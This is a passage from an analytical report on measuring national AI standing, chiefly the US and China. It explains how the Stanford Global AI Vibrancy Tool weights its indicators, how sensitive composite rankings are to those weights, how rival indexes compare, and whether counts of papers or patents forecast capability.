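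The gap between the United States and China is much wider in private investment than in users' votes, which split 56–44. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023.

Robot counts are equally poor evidence of skill. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that China accounted for 88.7% of the world's humanoid robot shipments in 2025. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested five policies on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, none completed a task.

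### How a composite ranking is built

Composite rankings reduce many indicators to one score per country. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is one of the best documented. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition that covers 36 countries and groups 42 indicators into eight "pillars", such as research, economy and infrastructure.

The tool first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

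100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. An indicator's weight in the final score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total.

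| Indicator | Share of pillar | Pillar's share of total | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor devices | 27.0% | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 38.5% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 21.6% | 17.1% | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 12.9% | 28.6% | 3.7% |
| AI patents granted | 11.4% | 28.6% | 3.3% |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 39.1% | 5.7% | 2.2% |

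In the vibrancy ranking, publishing a national strategy counts for more than producing notable models, and internet speed counts for about as much as notable models do. None of the 42 indicators is a benchmark score. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. They don't claim to measure the capability of its best systems, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily assume that they do.

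The weights also reflect the quality of the data. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each pillar a weight of only 2 out of 10, partly because the data covered some countries much better than others. Where a country has no value for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of all countries, so a country whose true value is below the median can score higher when its data is missing.

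### Two indicators and one weight

A ranking with only two indicators makes the effect of the weights easy to see. Suppose the leader on each indicator gets 100 and the other country gets a proportional score. On notable models, the United States gets 100 and China gets 60. On patents granted, China gets 100 and the United States gets 16.3, which is 12.1 divided by 74.2. If models have weight *w* and patents have the rest, the scores are

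United States: 100*w* + 16.3(1 − *w*)

China: 60*w* + 100(1 − *w*)

The United States comes first only if 40*w* is greater than 83.7(1 − *w*), which requires *w* to be above about 68%.

| Weight on models | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.2 | 80.0 |
| 53% | 60.6 | 78.8 |
| 68% | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| 80% | 83.3 | 68.0 |

China is well ahead in the 53% row, which uses the Vibrancy Tool's weights of 9 for models and 8 for patents.

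The threshold also depends on how the indicators are scaled. Adding up the two countries' shares of world totals, without scaling them to the leader, would raise it from 68% to 75%. Applying the tool's formula to the United States and China alone would lower it to 50%, because the trailing country would score zero on each indicator. The 53% weight that puts China ahead in the table would then put the United States ahead.

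The choice of indicator can matter more than either. If patent citations replaced patents granted, the United States would lead on both indicators and so rank first whatever the weights.

One extreme value can also make an indicator nearly useless for comparing the other countries. If China's 97,990 patents score 100, Europe's 3,890 score 4 and India's 530 score 0.5, so patents barely affect the order of the countries behind China and the United States.

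### How sensitive the published rankings are

In the full Vibrancy Tool, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023 and China scored 40.17. China does much worse than in the two-indicator example, partly because patents have only 11% of the weight in the research pillar. Foundation models, their associated datasets and applications, and notable models together have 26%.

America's first place is fairly secure because the country leads all three of the tool's sub-indices, which cover innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. Any weighted average of the three would keep it first.

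The order further down is much less certain. Only about nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. A country without a national AI strategy could gain up to 4.4 points by publishing one, nearly half that distance. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes to the weights can move such countries considerably in the ranking. Their website lets users change the weights, and they suggest that a later version could also let users test other ways of filling in missing data. A more systematic test would be to draw thousands of random sets of weights and publish the range of ranks for each country.

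Adjusting for population changes even the top of the ranking. Luxembourg comes first per person with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Both rankings are valid, since a minister in Luxembourg may want to know how much AI activity the country has for its size, while someone studying the world's supply of AI systems needs the absolute figures.

### Rival rankings and changing editions

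*The state of the art of existing AI indexes*, a 2025 report by the Portulans Institute, describes how other indexes choose, group and weight their indicators, but does not compare their results. The number of indicators ranges from 29 to 122 among the composite indexes that Fattorini and colleagues list alongside their own.

Two of these rankings differ on whether China is catching up with the United States. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) gives the Vibrancy Tool's scores for 2024 as 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China. The American lead on that ranking grew from about 30 points to 42 in one year. The index that 刘 describes, from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, has 41 indicators and covers 46 countries. On that index, the American lead shrank from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025.

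Much of the change in Stanford's scores may come from a new method. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, announce a "streamlined indicator set". According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the number of indicators fell from 42 to 23, and those on education, workforce and diversity now fall under a single talent pillar. The United Kingdom, which had done well on education, dropped from 27.21 points to 16.64 and from third place to fifth. Recalculating the 2023 scores with the new indicators would separate the effect of the method from any real decline.

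The Chinese index's result also depends on how its indicators are weighted. 刘 reports that the gap narrowed by more than ten points on each of several indicators, including AI patents granted per person and the number of high-impact machine learning models. China still trails on highly cited conference papers and computing power, and the gap in venture capital widened. An index that gave more weight to venture capital could show the overall gap growing.

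刘 also cites a claim that leading Chinese models are on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, with efficiency measured as an intelligence index divided by training compute. This ratio favours small models. If one model scores 100 and another scores 90 with half the compute, the second is rated 80% more efficient despite being weaker. The percentage is also arbitrary if the intelligence index, like the ECI, has no true zero.

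### Whether counts rise before performance does

A count would be most useful to forecasters if it rose before performance did. Economists often check for this with a *Granger test*, which asks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another. A simple version is

*g*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *g*(*t* − 1) + *c* × *n*(*t* − 1)

where *g* is the gain in performance in a year, *n* is the growth of a count such as papers, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers to estimate. If *c* is reliably different from zero, last year's papers add information that last year's performance didn't already contain.

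There are far too few yearly figures for this. Epoch's record scores start with GPT-4 in March 2023, so only 2024 and 2025 have complete yearly gains. With a one-year lag, that leaves one equation for three unknowns.

Hugging Face upload counts are available by quarter, which allows a finer comparison. Between 2023 and 2025, uploads fell most in the last quarter of 2024, from 260,000 to 217,000, and in the third quarter of 2025, from 295,000 to 257,000. OpenAI set ECI records in both quarters, with o1 and GPT-5. These two quarters give no reason to expect uploads to track the best models closely, though they can't rule out a longer lag.

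China's recent history offers some support for patents as an early sign of AI progress. China's share of AI patents rose from under 20% in 2015 to 74.2% in 2024, and by March 2026 its best model was close to the best American one. But Chinese researchers also published more papers over that period, and local governments were paying for patents. The American share of patents fell steeply, yet the top-rated model in March 2026 was still American. With two countries and several counts changing at once, it is impossible to tell which count, if any, was an early sign of better models.

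A successful product can also come first and attract researchers and investors, who then produce papers and patents about it. Stanford HAI counts more than 34,000 papers on generative AI for 2024 and describes their growth as sharp. Many of these papers were presumably responses to ChatGPT and its rivals. A count that follows performance will still correlate with it over a decade, but it gives no advance warning of changes in performance.

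The patent-based method for predicting improvement rates comes closer to being validated, because its developers compared their estimates with measured progress in 30 technologies, but none of these was AI. The idea that more AI papers, patents or models now will mean better systems later is therefore still untested.

### The case for counts

Counts have advantages over benchmarks. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, while the AI Index's patent series goes back to 2010 and its notable-model series to 2003. Counts also cover countries and companies that have never submitted a model to a leaderboard.

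The indicators are also hard to fake all at once. A government can pay for patent applications, but it can't easily make foreign inventors cite them, and it has little control over what developers abroad post on GitHub. When counts from separate sources move in the same direction, manipulation of any one count is less likely to be the explanation.

Several indicators show a decline in the American share of AI activity. The United States has a smaller share of patents than in 2015 and fewer of the 100 most-cited papers than in 2021. Its share of GitHub AI projects with at least ten stars fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025. The GitHub data miss Chinese developers who use domestic sites such as Gitee, but the other figures have different faults, so the three together are strong evidence that AI research and development has spread to more countries.

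Agreement among the counts can support a conclusion about activity, but not one about capability. Patents, papers and software projects can all increase because a government or a group of investors spent more money. If the money went to repetitive work, every count would rise, but the systems might not improve.

### What forecasters can do with the counts

Some forecasts only need to predict activity, so they require no theory of how capability grows. Regulators can use Epoch's projection of models above a compute threshold to estimate how many models a rule might cover, and suppliers can use the IFR's forecast of robot installations in 2029 to estimate demand. There is still little evidence of how accurate these forecasts are, because the IFR's target year is three years away and developers' secrecy makes Epoch's projection difficult to check.

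Forecasting capability from counts requires a way to convert one into the other, and the growth rates suggest that no simple conversion exists. At their 2024 growth rates, AI papers would take about 11 years to double and patents about nine. The ECI's recent trend would correspond to METR's time horizon doubling about every four months. A forecaster who used growth in papers to estimate the pace of progress would have expected far less improvement than the benchmarks showed.

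Extrapolating a composite ranking is also risky. In the Chinese index, the United States' lead over China has been shrinking by about two points a year, and at that rate China would catch up around 2034. Extending the linear trend between Stanford's 2023 and 2024 scores would instead show the US lead growing every year.

The Vibrancy Tool's past scores allow one test of its use in forecasts. China ranked first in 2017, the earliest year scored, but the United States overtook it in 2018 and had nearly twice its score by 2023. A 2017 forecast that China would keep its lead would have failed within a year, though nobody could have based it on these exact scores, because Stanford calculated them later. The test also shows only whether earlier rankings predict later ones, since the scores include no direct measure of how well the models perform.

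Forecasters who predict a count need to name the source and edition that will settle the forecast. A forecast of 55 notable American models for 2025 would have been too high according to the AI Index chapter and too low according to its web page. Forecasts about papers and patents take longer to check. The AI Index published its 2024 totals for these in April 2026, so at the same pace a forecast for 2026 could not be checked until the spring of 2028.
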